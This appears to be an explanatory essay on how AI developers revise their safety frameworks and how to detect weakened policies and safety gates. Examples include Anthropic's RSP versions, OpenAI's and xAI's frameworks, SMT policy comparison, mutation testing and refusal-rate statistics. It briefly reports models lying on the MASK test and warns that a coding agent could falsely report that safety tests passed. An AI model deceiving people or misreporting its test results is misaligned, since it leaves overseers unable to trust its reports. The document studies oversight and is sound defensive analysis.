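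In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) adds that the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

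Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives as a further reason that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group The Midas Project. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But a rule that makes an honest measurement extremely damaging to a company is dangerous when the company does its own measuring.

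Version 3.0 weakened the framework substantially, and the change was public. Karnofsky called the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new version. The official announcement is less direct. It explains the new structure at length without using the word "pause", and the changelog entry is only two sentences and a link.

The same rewrite removed a requirement that was close to taking effect. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Other reporting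 partly made up for the loss. Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its frontier models, and version 3.0 requires a broader risk report every three to six months.

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, and they value the risk reports, which also cover some models the company uses only internally. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. However, a pause would have been a credible warning to governments and competitors, which a published report can hardly match. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

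### Four revisions in fourteen weeks

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research and states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Weaker than one reading of the old text, about the same as another |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
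| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from the changelog |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the research threshold again, sends unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, and requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed |

The threshold for automated AI research changed most. Raising it weakens the policy, because the extra safeguards start later.

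Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace. This could mean that AI doubles the pace of progress or that it doubles researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress, which is harder to double because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. In an example from the policy, a year of normal progress makes training nine times more effective. These gains multiply, so two years of progress in one year would make training 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

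Version 3.4 dealt with a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research while other sources of progress dry up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means AI could take over much of the research without triggering the safeguards, as long as the overall pace did not double.

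Anthropic treats these edits mostly as clarifications. It wrote on its web page that version 3.1 did not significantly alter the policy's substance, though in the policy's changelog it noted "some substantive changes" to the research threshold.

The wording soon mattered, because Anthropic's models were so close to the research threshold that a small change in its definition could decide whether they had crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section near the front on what had changed in the RSP since the previous report. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, and Anthropic judged that they had not crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but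 considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the unredacted report's figures, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards "not crossed".

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This is evidence against the suspicion that it kept rewording the threshold to avoid ever having to declare it met. But meeting the threshold now has milder consequences than the old policy implied. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and outside review of its risk reports, none of which requires it to stop.

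Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026. By then, Amodei (2026) had announced several new voluntary steps elsewhere, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". One is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it far too short to matter.

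The wait makes Anthropic's rules stricter, but it isn't in version 3.4 of the RSP. Anthropic has to log changes to the RSP but not to its chief executive's essays, so it could cut the wait to seven days without having to record the change in any changelog.

### OpenAI's revision and a disputed clause

OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and "stronger requirements" for reducing them. The new version is also looser in several ways. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, which no longer include persuasion.

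*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI will now deal with persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. One safety researcher called this reasonable because the risk is vague and difficult to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering a risk's priority just as their models approached it.

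The new framework also has an escape clause. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Like Anthropic's clause, this makes the strictness of one company's framework depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the document. The framework's appendix of changes is incomplete. OpenAI made its decision about persuasion openly and stated an alternative, but when a company leaves a change off its list, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone decided on it as a safety matter. They therefore cannot rule out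 that the company silently weakened its requirements.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, finds the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. A vague clause also lets the company choose a convenient reading later.

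Such a dispute arose in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Gallagher reports that it was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Critics, including Adler, argued that under the framework this rating alone required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods.

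The two readings can be set out as rules:

| Reading | Safeguards against misalignment apply if |
|---|---|
| The critics' | Cybersecurity capability is High |
| OpenAI's | Cybersecurity capability is High, and the model has long-range autonomy |

A second condition can only make the rule apply less often, as with the extra line in the Rego policy on password logins. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so if it treats a missing measurement as "no", the rule applies to no model.

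The framework's wording did not change, so a diff would show nothing. Writing the requirement as code would at least have exposed the question earlier, because the programmer would have had to decide whether to write one condition or two. The gate's behaviour before the launch would then have shown which reading OpenAI used.

Google had a similar dispute in the same month. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. According to Gallagher, an updated "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had run further safety tests. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, which suggests that the mode may already have been using a newer model. A framework cannot settle such a case unless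 it defines what counts as a new model.

### xAI's limit on lying

Most frameworks leave the final decision to judgement, but xAI's framework of August 2025 has a rule much closer to a gate, which a script could enforce in one line. Gallagher reports that a model may not go into use if it lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will knowingly make false statements under pressure.

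One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. This argument has some logic, since MASK tests what a model tells people and a coding model has fewer occasions to mislead the public. Gallagher replies that a model that edits files and runs commands may pose a greater risk of getting out of control, which is the risk the limit exists to address. A coding agent can also do a lot of damage by falsely reporting that all the safety tests have passed.

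If a CI server had enforced the limit, the release would have failed. xAI could still have released the model, but somebody would first have had to exempt coding models in the file:

```
- applies_to: all_models
+ applies_to: all_models_except_coding
```

A reviewer could then have asked for a safety reason. People applied the rule by hand, so xAI could decide that the model was out of scope without changing the framework.

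A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also describes it as just below the threshold, so it must be the share of answers in which the model lied. The model met the requirement by one percentage point. If the test had 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so the model could easily have scored above 50% in a second run on different questions. The limit is also lenient, since a model that lies in nearly half of its answers on the test can pass.

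### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar duties on companies that sign it.

Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The RAISE Act also requires a developer to republish its framework after a material change. The European code has the most detailed rules on versions. Signatories must give each update a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and must provide the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

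Under these rules, a company can still weaken its framework without anyone's permission. It is harder to do so silently, because the company has to write down a reason for each change and may reconsider if it cannot think of one. The main gap in California's SB 53 is the word "material", since the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. Anthropic called its insider footnote minor, and a company that considered a similar change minor under SB 53 might not publish a justification.

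When the law requires a company to follow its framework, releasing a model in breach of that framework can lead to a penalty. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher. If the company changes the framework first and then releases the same model, it has complied. This gives companies a reason to weaken a requirement before a launch instead of breaking it. Because they have 30 days to publish the justification for a change, it can appear after the model is released.

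The duties may not apply to the best-known documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its internal practice. If the legal duty applies only to the compliance document, a company can rewrite its more demanding voluntary policy without having to explain the change to the state.

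One argument for this arrangement is that a company that faced penalties for every sentence of its most ambitious policy would probably write a less ambitious one. With two documents, it can keep a strict policy as a public goal and a modest one as a legal minimum. But readers then need to know which document contains a given promise and how easily the company can withdraw it.

The evidence so far suggests that a duty to publish makes weakening a framework more embarrassing but seldom prevents it. Critics could examine the insider footnote within days because Anthropic had posted a redline, but Anthropic did not restore the old text. Nor did it restore the commitment to pause after version 3.0 was criticized.

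### Whether companies should be free to revise their frameworks

A framework that nobody can revise would soon be a bad one. Anthropic wrote its first RSP when language models were essentially chat programs, and some of its requirements turned out to rest on tests that did not work. If the text had been fixed, the company would have had to follow rules it believed were wrong, ignore them, or interpret them so that they no longer constrained it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and xAI's exemption for its coding model suggest that companies readily choose the last option. This is worse for outsiders than an open amendment because the published commitments remain stricter than what the company actually does.

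However, companies that write their own rules can rewrite them whenever compliance becomes burdensome. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes a later review for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The seven reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds. Several reviewers were already known for their concern about advanced AI, which may have affected their grades, but this matters less for the finding about pauses because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts.

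Companies have also kept or strengthened some parts of their frameworks. Anthropic built its ASL-3 filters because the RSP required them, and it has kept them through every later version. In version 3.2, it gave the trustees more power. After twice revising its definition of the research threshold, it declared the threshold met. When companies have substantially weakened their frameworks, the changes have mostly affected safeguards that they had promised for the future and would have found burdensome.

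The timing of these edits is also suggestive. Anthropic changed the insider footnote eight days before the standard first applied to a model, and removed the entry-level research threshold two weeks after writing that the threshold was hard to rule out. The company may lower requirements when they are about to constrain it, or people may find the flaws in a clause when they first try to apply it. The dates alone cannot show which explanation is right, because Anthropic releases models so often that almost any edit will fall near a launch.

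A delay would guard against the problem described in the first explanation while still allowing the corrections that the second calls for. Anthropic currently promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, which can mean no notice. It could instead wait 60 days after publishing a weaker version before putting it into effect, and keep models already in testing under the old one. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had three options in May 2025: meet the old insider standard, postpone Claude Opus 4, or state publicly that it was launching the model without meeting its own policy.

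## Detecting a weaker version before it is merged

A notice period gives critics weeks to compare two versions of a framework. The reviewer of a pull request often has minutes and works mainly from a diff, in which a small change to the text can have a large effect. Suppose the hospital lets doctors and pharmacists open a patient's prescriptions unless it has suspended their account:

```
- allow if (doctor or pharmacist) and not suspended
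+ allow if doctor or pharmacist and not suspended
```

A programmer might remove the brackets to tidy up the line. But most programming languages apply "and" before "or", so the new line checks only pharmacists for suspension, and a suspended doctor can now open every prescription. Even a one-character change can weaken a policy, as with the missing slash at the end of a trusted registry's name. By contrast, a developer can rename every variable in a thousand-line policy and reorder its rules without changing any decision.

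People find it hard to recognise a harmless rewrite. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) gave 41 students and software engineers two cloud policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. Only 18 saw that the second policy added no access, and 16 that it removed none. With a tool that summarised the difference, 39 and 38 answered correctly. Everyone used the tool on their second attempt at the same policies, but the researchers estimate that practice alone would have raised the scores only to about 29. The study did not test how often people miss a change that does loosen a policy.

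A diff also hides problems in lines that did not change. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) built seven test cases from real repairs to access-control flaws, each time leaving out one check that the repair had added. In all seven, the missing check belonged outside the changed lines, and in two, a reviewer needed evidence from files that the change did not touch.

### Searching for a request that only the new version allows

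For access rules, a program can compare what two versions do instead of how they read. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes the comparison as two searches, one in each direction:

| Does the new version allow a request that the old one denied? | Does it deny a request that the old one allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The two are equivalent |
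| Yes | No | The new version is weaker |
| No | Yes | The new version is stricter |
| Yes | Yes | Neither is weaker overall, but the change contains a weakening |

An SMT solver carries out the searches. It takes a logical formula and tries either to find values that make the formula true or to prove that there are none. For the hospital's rule, write *d* for "is a doctor", *p* for "is a pharmacist" and *s* for "is suspended":

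- Old: (*d* or *p*) and not *s*
- New: *d* or (*p* and not *s*)

The first search looks for values that make the new rule true and the old one false. If *s* is false, both rules reduce to "*d* or *p*", so they agree. If *s* is true, the old rule is false for everybody and the new one reduces to *d*. The rules therefore differ only for suspended doctors, and the solver returns one as a counterexample:

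```
doctor = true
pharmacist = false
suspended = true
```

The second search finds nothing, because the old rule allows a request only when *s* is false, and the two rules agree whenever *s* is false. The new version is therefore strictly weaker. The reviewer now only has to decide whether a suspended doctor should see prescriptions, without working out what the brackets do.

A person could check all eight combinations of three yes-or-no facts, but real policies also contain file names and addresses, which have a practically unlimited number of possible values. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, give the example of a university course. One policy lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Another lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not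 read the answers. If a tester tries a student and an assistant on both files, the two policies give the same four decisions, but only the second lets a stranger read the answers or a student read the class roster.

### What the comparison tools guarantee

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, an early tool of this kind. In the paper's example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy, and a careless programmer gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists the eight kinds of request that the new version permits and the old one did not. Four involve final grades, which assistants were not supposed to handle, so an attentive administrator would notice the mistake even if nobody had written a rule about it.

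Margrave can find the differences between two versions of a policy without a complete statement of who should have access to what. This is useful because many organisations have no such statement. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) quotes earlier researchers who found the intended policy undefined in most of the settings they studied. Somebody still has to judge the differences, and Margrave handles only part of its policy language, XACML. Complex conditions are among the features it leaves out.

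Backes and colleagues describe Zelkova, a later tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses on its customers' policies. Zelkova can analyze text patterns such as `cs240/*`. It answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if its solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it cannot handle.

AWS built this into a check that customers can run themselves, announced in *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023). AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the old policy lets people start and stop only the servers labelled with their own user name. The new version drops that condition, and the check returns "FAIL". The check can run on every pull request and post the result as a comment.

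According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the check returns a failure in the rare cases where it cannot decide, so a pass is strong evidence that the edit grants no new access. However, the check uses only the text of the two policies and can't, for instance, look up whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. It also reports only one offending statement at a time, so a developer may have to run it repeatedly, and AWS charges for each run.

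Amazon went further by designing a policy language, Cedar, to be easy to analyse. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain that they restricted the language so that its translation into logic would be sound (the analysis never misses a difference), complete (every difference it reports is real) and decidable (a method exists for settling every question). They write that no earlier authorization language had such a translation.

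*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes machine-checked proofs that five Cedar analyses are sound and complete. The proofs assume that the solver is correct and that the requests and data fit the declared schema, which lists the kinds of user, resource and action in the application. Zelkova is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows why a team should also review changes that make the rules stricter. A photo-sharing app has one long rule that lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into three shorter rules, one of which blocks private files. The new version looks equivalent, but the comparison finds it stricter because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

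### Where logical comparison stops

The company's registry rule is in Rego, so it does not get Cedar's guarantee. Tools are appearing for other languages too. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a verifier for CEL, a small language for writing conditions. Developers state what must never happen, and the verifier looks for a request that would violate that rule. In the sample output, it finds a privileged request to a production system that would go through without approval. Google suggests running the verifier on changes written by AI. Unlike a comparison of versions, it finds only violations of rules that someone has thought to state.

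A language model's explanation of whether an edit loosens a policy, however fluent, is no substitute for a solver's search, which covers every request. When Vatsa, Hall and Eiers gave reasoning models a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, the models predicted only 59–68% of the decisions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. A model can be more useful for putting the solver's answer into plain words.

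A formal comparison can find the missing brackets, which a simple text search would miss, and it takes well under a second for a rule in a language with good tools. Some practitioners still think the mathematics is excessive. The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* presents a simplified version of Zelkova and argues that its formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". This is plausible for blatant mistakes, such as a policy that grants access to everyone, because a text search can find them.

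If a team compares each version only with the previous one, reviewers can still approve a gradual loosening. AWS therefore also lets customers compare an edit with a fixed reference policy that sets the most any version may allow. A series of small edits then can't add a forbidden permission unless someone changes the reference.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a "ceiling", the most a policy may allow, and a "floor", the least it must allow. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album with her band. The ceiling prevents anyone from downloading tracks under embargo, and the floor ensures that band members can download the rest. A language model writes the policy only after a reviewer has approved the small pieces from which the system calculates these limits. In 200 tasks with a known correct policy, this method produced an equivalent policy in 178, compared with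 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

The limits can use only the distinctions that the schema records. If it records that somebody is a "band member" but not which band they belong to, members of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the mistake. None of these methods can compare two versions of the AI assistant, because nobody can translate its behaviour into a formula of this kind.

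### Testing the tests

When a solver cannot compare the rules, a team depends on its tests, which may also have become weaker. Mutation testing measures what those tests can detect. A tool makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the tests do not detect that change.

Suppose the registry rule has two tests. A pod whose only image is `org.internal/web:4.1` must pass, and one whose only image is `docker.io/someone/logger:2.0` must be rejected. Four mutants give these results:

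| Deliberate change to the rule | Do the two tests catch it? | A test that would |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word `not` | Yes, because the good pod is rejected | |
| Look for "pod" instead of "Pod" | Yes, because the bad pod passes | |
| Drop the slash from `org.internal/` | No | An image from `org.internal.example.com` |
| Check only the first container | No | A pod with a good container first and a bad one second |

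Mutation testing can find untested parts of a check, but it cannot detect that part of the requirement was never encoded. No mutant of this rule would reveal the gap for init containers, because the rule has no line about them to alter.

Stand-in assistants can also expose a weakened test. For example, a stand-in that gives one usable answer fails the old nerve-agent test, which allowed none, but passes the edited version, which allows two. CI could run the old and new tests on the same set of stand-ins and block the merge if fewer fail the new tests, whether a person or a coding agent made the edit.

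The main drawbacks of mutation testing are the computing time and the mutants that behave exactly like the original. In the paper with the user study, Vatsa and colleagues compared 546 machine-generated mutants of cloud policies with their originals. Of these, 302 were looser, 48 were stricter, 44 were looser in some ways and stricter in others, and 126 allowed exactly the same requests. The other 26 comparisons timed out. No test can catch a mutant that behaves like the original, so a developer could waste time trying to write one. If a solver supports the policy language, it can discard many of these mutants first.

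A counterexample from a solver also makes a good permanent test. The hospital could store the suspended doctor's request as a test case and require every future version to deny it. In *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, Martin and Xie (2007) warn that hand-written tests often miss some of a policy's behaviour, and they generate tests by comparing versions.

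A known-bad example can still stop testing the rule it was written for. If somebody renames a field, the system may reject the old request because it is malformed, and the test will pass even if suspended doctors can get in. The test file for Cedar's command-line tool therefore has fields for the expected decision ("allow" or "deny"), the rules that should produce it, and the expected number of errors. A team should also require special approval to delete an example, since deleting a failing example is the quickest way to get rid of the failure.

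Related tools look for rules that have no effect. Cedar Analysis reports permissions that can never apply because their conditions contradict each other, and permissions that a prohibition always overrides. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight published example applications and found possible mistakes of a similar kind in three.

For the AI assistant, the known-bad example can be a whole system. The company could keep a copy with the safety filter switched off and confirm before each release that the gate blocks it. This check would reveal an empty list of test requests or a broken scorer. Detecting a smaller loss, such as a threshold lowered from 99% to 96.5%, requires a different method, because an assistant without a filter would probably fail at both thresholds.

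### Telling 99% from 98%

Suppose the old assistant refuses 99% of dangerous requests and the new one 98%. The failure rate has doubled, but a test suite may easily miss it. How many prompts a team needs depends on two choices. The usual ones are a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, counting errors in both directions, and an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, known as the test's power. The number of prompts for each version is then approximately

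*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. With 0.99 and 0.98, the square bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001. So *n* is about 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or roughly 2,300 prompts per version.

| Old refusal rate | New refusal rate | Prompts per version |
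|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.5% | 7,700 |
| 99% | 98% | 2,300 |
| 99% | 97% | 770 |
| 99% | 96.5% | 550 |
| 99% | 95% | 280 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 23,500 |

If a change lowers the pass rate from 99% to 98%, a team that runs 200 prompts on each version should expect two failures from the old version and four from the new one. An exact test would detect that drop only about one time in 20. Even with 1,000 prompts per version, the team would miss it more often than not.

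The table also shows why a fixed baseline matters. If the assistant loses half a point with each of five releases, detecting the first loss takes 7,700 prompts, while detecting the total loss by comparing the fifth release with the original takes 550. A company that keeps its last properly reviewed model, or at least that model's answers, can therefore detect a slow decline with far fewer prompts than one that always compares each release with the previous one.

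Giving both versions the same prompts also helps, because the team can then count only the prompts on which the versions differ. In the best case, where the new version fails every prompt the old one failed plus some others, about 800 prompts are enough to detect a drop from 99% to 98%. If the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, sharing prompts doesn't reduce the number needed. Adding rewordings of the same few questions doesn't help much either, because the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong.

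Good grading can cost more than the prompts. Testing two versions on 2,300 prompts each produces 4,600 answers, which would take a chemist 230 hours to grade at three minutes each. A language model can grade them for far less money, but its mistakes make it harder to detect a difference between the versions. If it wrongly fails 1% of good refusals, the team needs about 3,900 prompts per version instead of 2,300. A company that tests 20 separate requirements at the 5% level also has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even when nothing has changed.

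A gate that blocks only statistically significant declines rewards small test suites, because hardly any decline is significant with few prompts. The company can instead require evidence that the new version is less than one percentage point worse. If both versions really refuse 99% of prompts, testing each on about 1,200 prompts gives the new one an 80% chance of passing, with a 5% risk of approving a version that is a full point worse. With 200 prompts, most good versions would fail, and the company would have to collect more evidence or have someone openly accept the uncertainty.

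### Rules about who may loosen what

The remaining methods do not measure whether a version is weaker. They make it more likely that somebody competent considers the question.

The safety lead should own every file that can change a safety decision, including the glossary and the CI settings. The file that lists the owners also needs protection, because otherwise an engineer can remove the safety lead's name from it and then merge a change the lead would have refused.

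People can also bypass ownership rules, often without meaning to, by moving a decision to a file that nobody protects. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) demonstrates this with a deployment file that runs a script, which reads a list of permissions. A gate that checked only the approved deployment file still accepted it after the researchers added administrator rights to the list. When the approval covered all three files, the gate rejected the change. In another demonstration, a one-line edit cut the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, while the approved policy module stayed the same.

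Each extra protected file means more approval requests for its owner, who may start to approve them without reading. AWS suggests letting its policy checks approve conforming edits automatically, so that people have more time to review the rest. This works if the checks are sound, but a simple text search would also approve the edits it fails to catch, which are the ones that most need a human reader.

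A team can require each safety edit to have its own pull request, a milder version of the RTEMS rule of one item per commit. CI can enforce this by rejecting any change that touches both a safety file and an ordinary one. The best evidence that this helps is indirect. In the reviews that Spadini and colleagues analysed, tests drew more comments when the change contained no production code, but such changes may differ in other ways. Splitting a change also takes time and can leave a requirement and its test temporarily inconsistent.

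**Waivers that expire.** A waiver can carry its own end date:

```
- image:   docker.io/someone/logger:2.0
  reason:  our own copy is not ready yet
  owner:   platform team
  expires: 2027-03-01
```

After that date, the gate ignores the waiver and blocks the image again. A forgotten waiver therefore lapses instead of staying in force like most of the exclusions in Sigma. The gate should warn the owner a couple of weeks ahead, because otherwise the deadline may block an urgent repair outside working hours. Short deadlines also create work. A company with 60 waivers and a 90-day limit would have about 240 renewals a year, nearly five a week, and people might soon approve them all by habit. Allowing longer periods for harmless cases and requiring a more senior approver for a second renewal would keep the number manageable.

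**Thresholds that only tighten.** A one-way threshold lets any reviewer approve a stricter value but requires the safety lead's approval for a looser one:

```
old = min_refusal_rate in the main version
new = min_refusal_rate in this change
if new < old and the safety lead has not approved: fail
```

The script must specify which direction is stricter for each setting, since a higher `max_harm_score` is looser. CI should run the main version's copy of the script, because a pull request could otherwise change the script along with the threshold.

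This rule would have sent all five half-point reductions to someone responsible for safety. It can also preserve mistakes, because a number that is too strict is harder to change than one that is too loose. The problem is worse if a team automatically raises the threshold to the best score so far. An assistant that refuses 99% of requests in the long run will score 99.6% or better on about 3% of its 1,000-prompt runs. After one such run, the same assistant would fail the gate about 97% of the time.

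Engineers who cannot get a badly set threshold corrected will look for a way around the gate, such as leaving difficult prompts out of the test. The safety lead therefore has to respond within a day or two to requests to loosen a threshold, and has to be willing to approve the good ones. Stricter rules can also do harm, as when a short timeout makes doctors lose half-written prescriptions, so some changes that tighten a rule should get the same review.

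## What a version history proves to an auditor

When a safety lead approves a looser threshold, the version history records the approval, and months later somebody who wasn't there may have to rely on that record. Suppose a newspaper reports in November that the company's assistant told a user how to make a nerve-agent precursor. The user was talking to release 212, released on 14 September. The company replies that SR-014 had covered precursors since March, that the safety lead approved the wording, and that the release passed its gate. An auditor has to check whether these three claims are true.

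### Six claims about one release

The company's reply rests on several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What the repository contains | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| SR-014 covered precursors before 14 September | A commit with that text and a date | An independent record of when the commit reached the server |
| The chemist wrote the change | Her name in the author field | A login record, or a signature made with her key |
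| The safety lead approved it | At most a line in the commit message | The review record, and the rules at the time on who could approve |
| The gate ran on this version and passed | The test script and the stored requests | The CI log, the assistant's answers and the version of the grader |
| Users got what the company built from this version | Perhaps a label such as "release-212" | A build record, and a record of what the servers were running |
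| The assistant gave nobody workable instructions | Nothing | Tests, monitoring of real conversations and incident reports |

GitHub and similar services store approvals and check results in their own databases, so an auditor who receives a copy of the repository has to ask for them separately. CI logs are the most urgent to request, because many services delete them after a few months. If the gate used a language model as its grader, the company should also have kept the answers and grades, since the same grader may no longer be available for a second run.

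Version control is most useful for the first claim. Within seconds, the auditor can retrieve the exact wording of SR-014 on any date, provided the recorded dates are right.

### Names, dates and rewritten history

*Version Control*, part of an AI governance framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, lists four properties that a version history needs, and Git alone does not provide them all. The firm must protect the history against tampering, restrict access to it, and keep it for as long as it may be needed, and the system must record who made each change.

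Git takes the author's name from a setting on the developer's own computer and the date from that computer's clock. Anyone can override both:

```
git commit --author="Safety Lead <lead@company.example>" --date="2026-03-02 09:00"
```

The author names in a version history can be forged. In March 2021, somebody who had broken into the Git server of the programming language PHP added two malicious commits, described as typo fixes, under the names of two of its leading developers. Other developers caught the commits before a release went out.

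Signing commits makes it harder to commit under someone else's name. The developer's computer adds a signature that only a holder of her private key could have produced, and the server can refuse unsigned commits. The signature proves only that someone used her key. If she lets a coding agent commit from her laptop, its commits may carry her signature whether or not she has read them. The signature also doesn't prove the commit's date, because her computer supplies it. To check the date, the auditor needs the server's log of when the commit arrived.

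Rewritten history can be hard to notice. Git identifies each commit by a fingerprint computed from its content, author, dates and message, and from the previous commit's fingerprint. Altering an old commit therefore changes its fingerprint and that of every commit after it. FINOS notes that this makes silent tampering detectable, but the person checking must know at least one of the fingerprints from before the change.

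Suppose an engineer replaces the five commits that took the refusal gate from 99% to 96.5% with a single one, dated January, with the message "agreed after hazard review". The new history is consistent, so an auditor who sees only that version will find nothing wrong. An auditor who wrote down the latest fingerprint in September will find that it has disappeared from the main version. One fingerprint is enough to verify all the history before it, so recording one at each visit is probably the easiest precaution an auditor can take. The old commits may also survive elsewhere, since every clone of a Git repository is a complete copy, as Platschek and McGuire point out.

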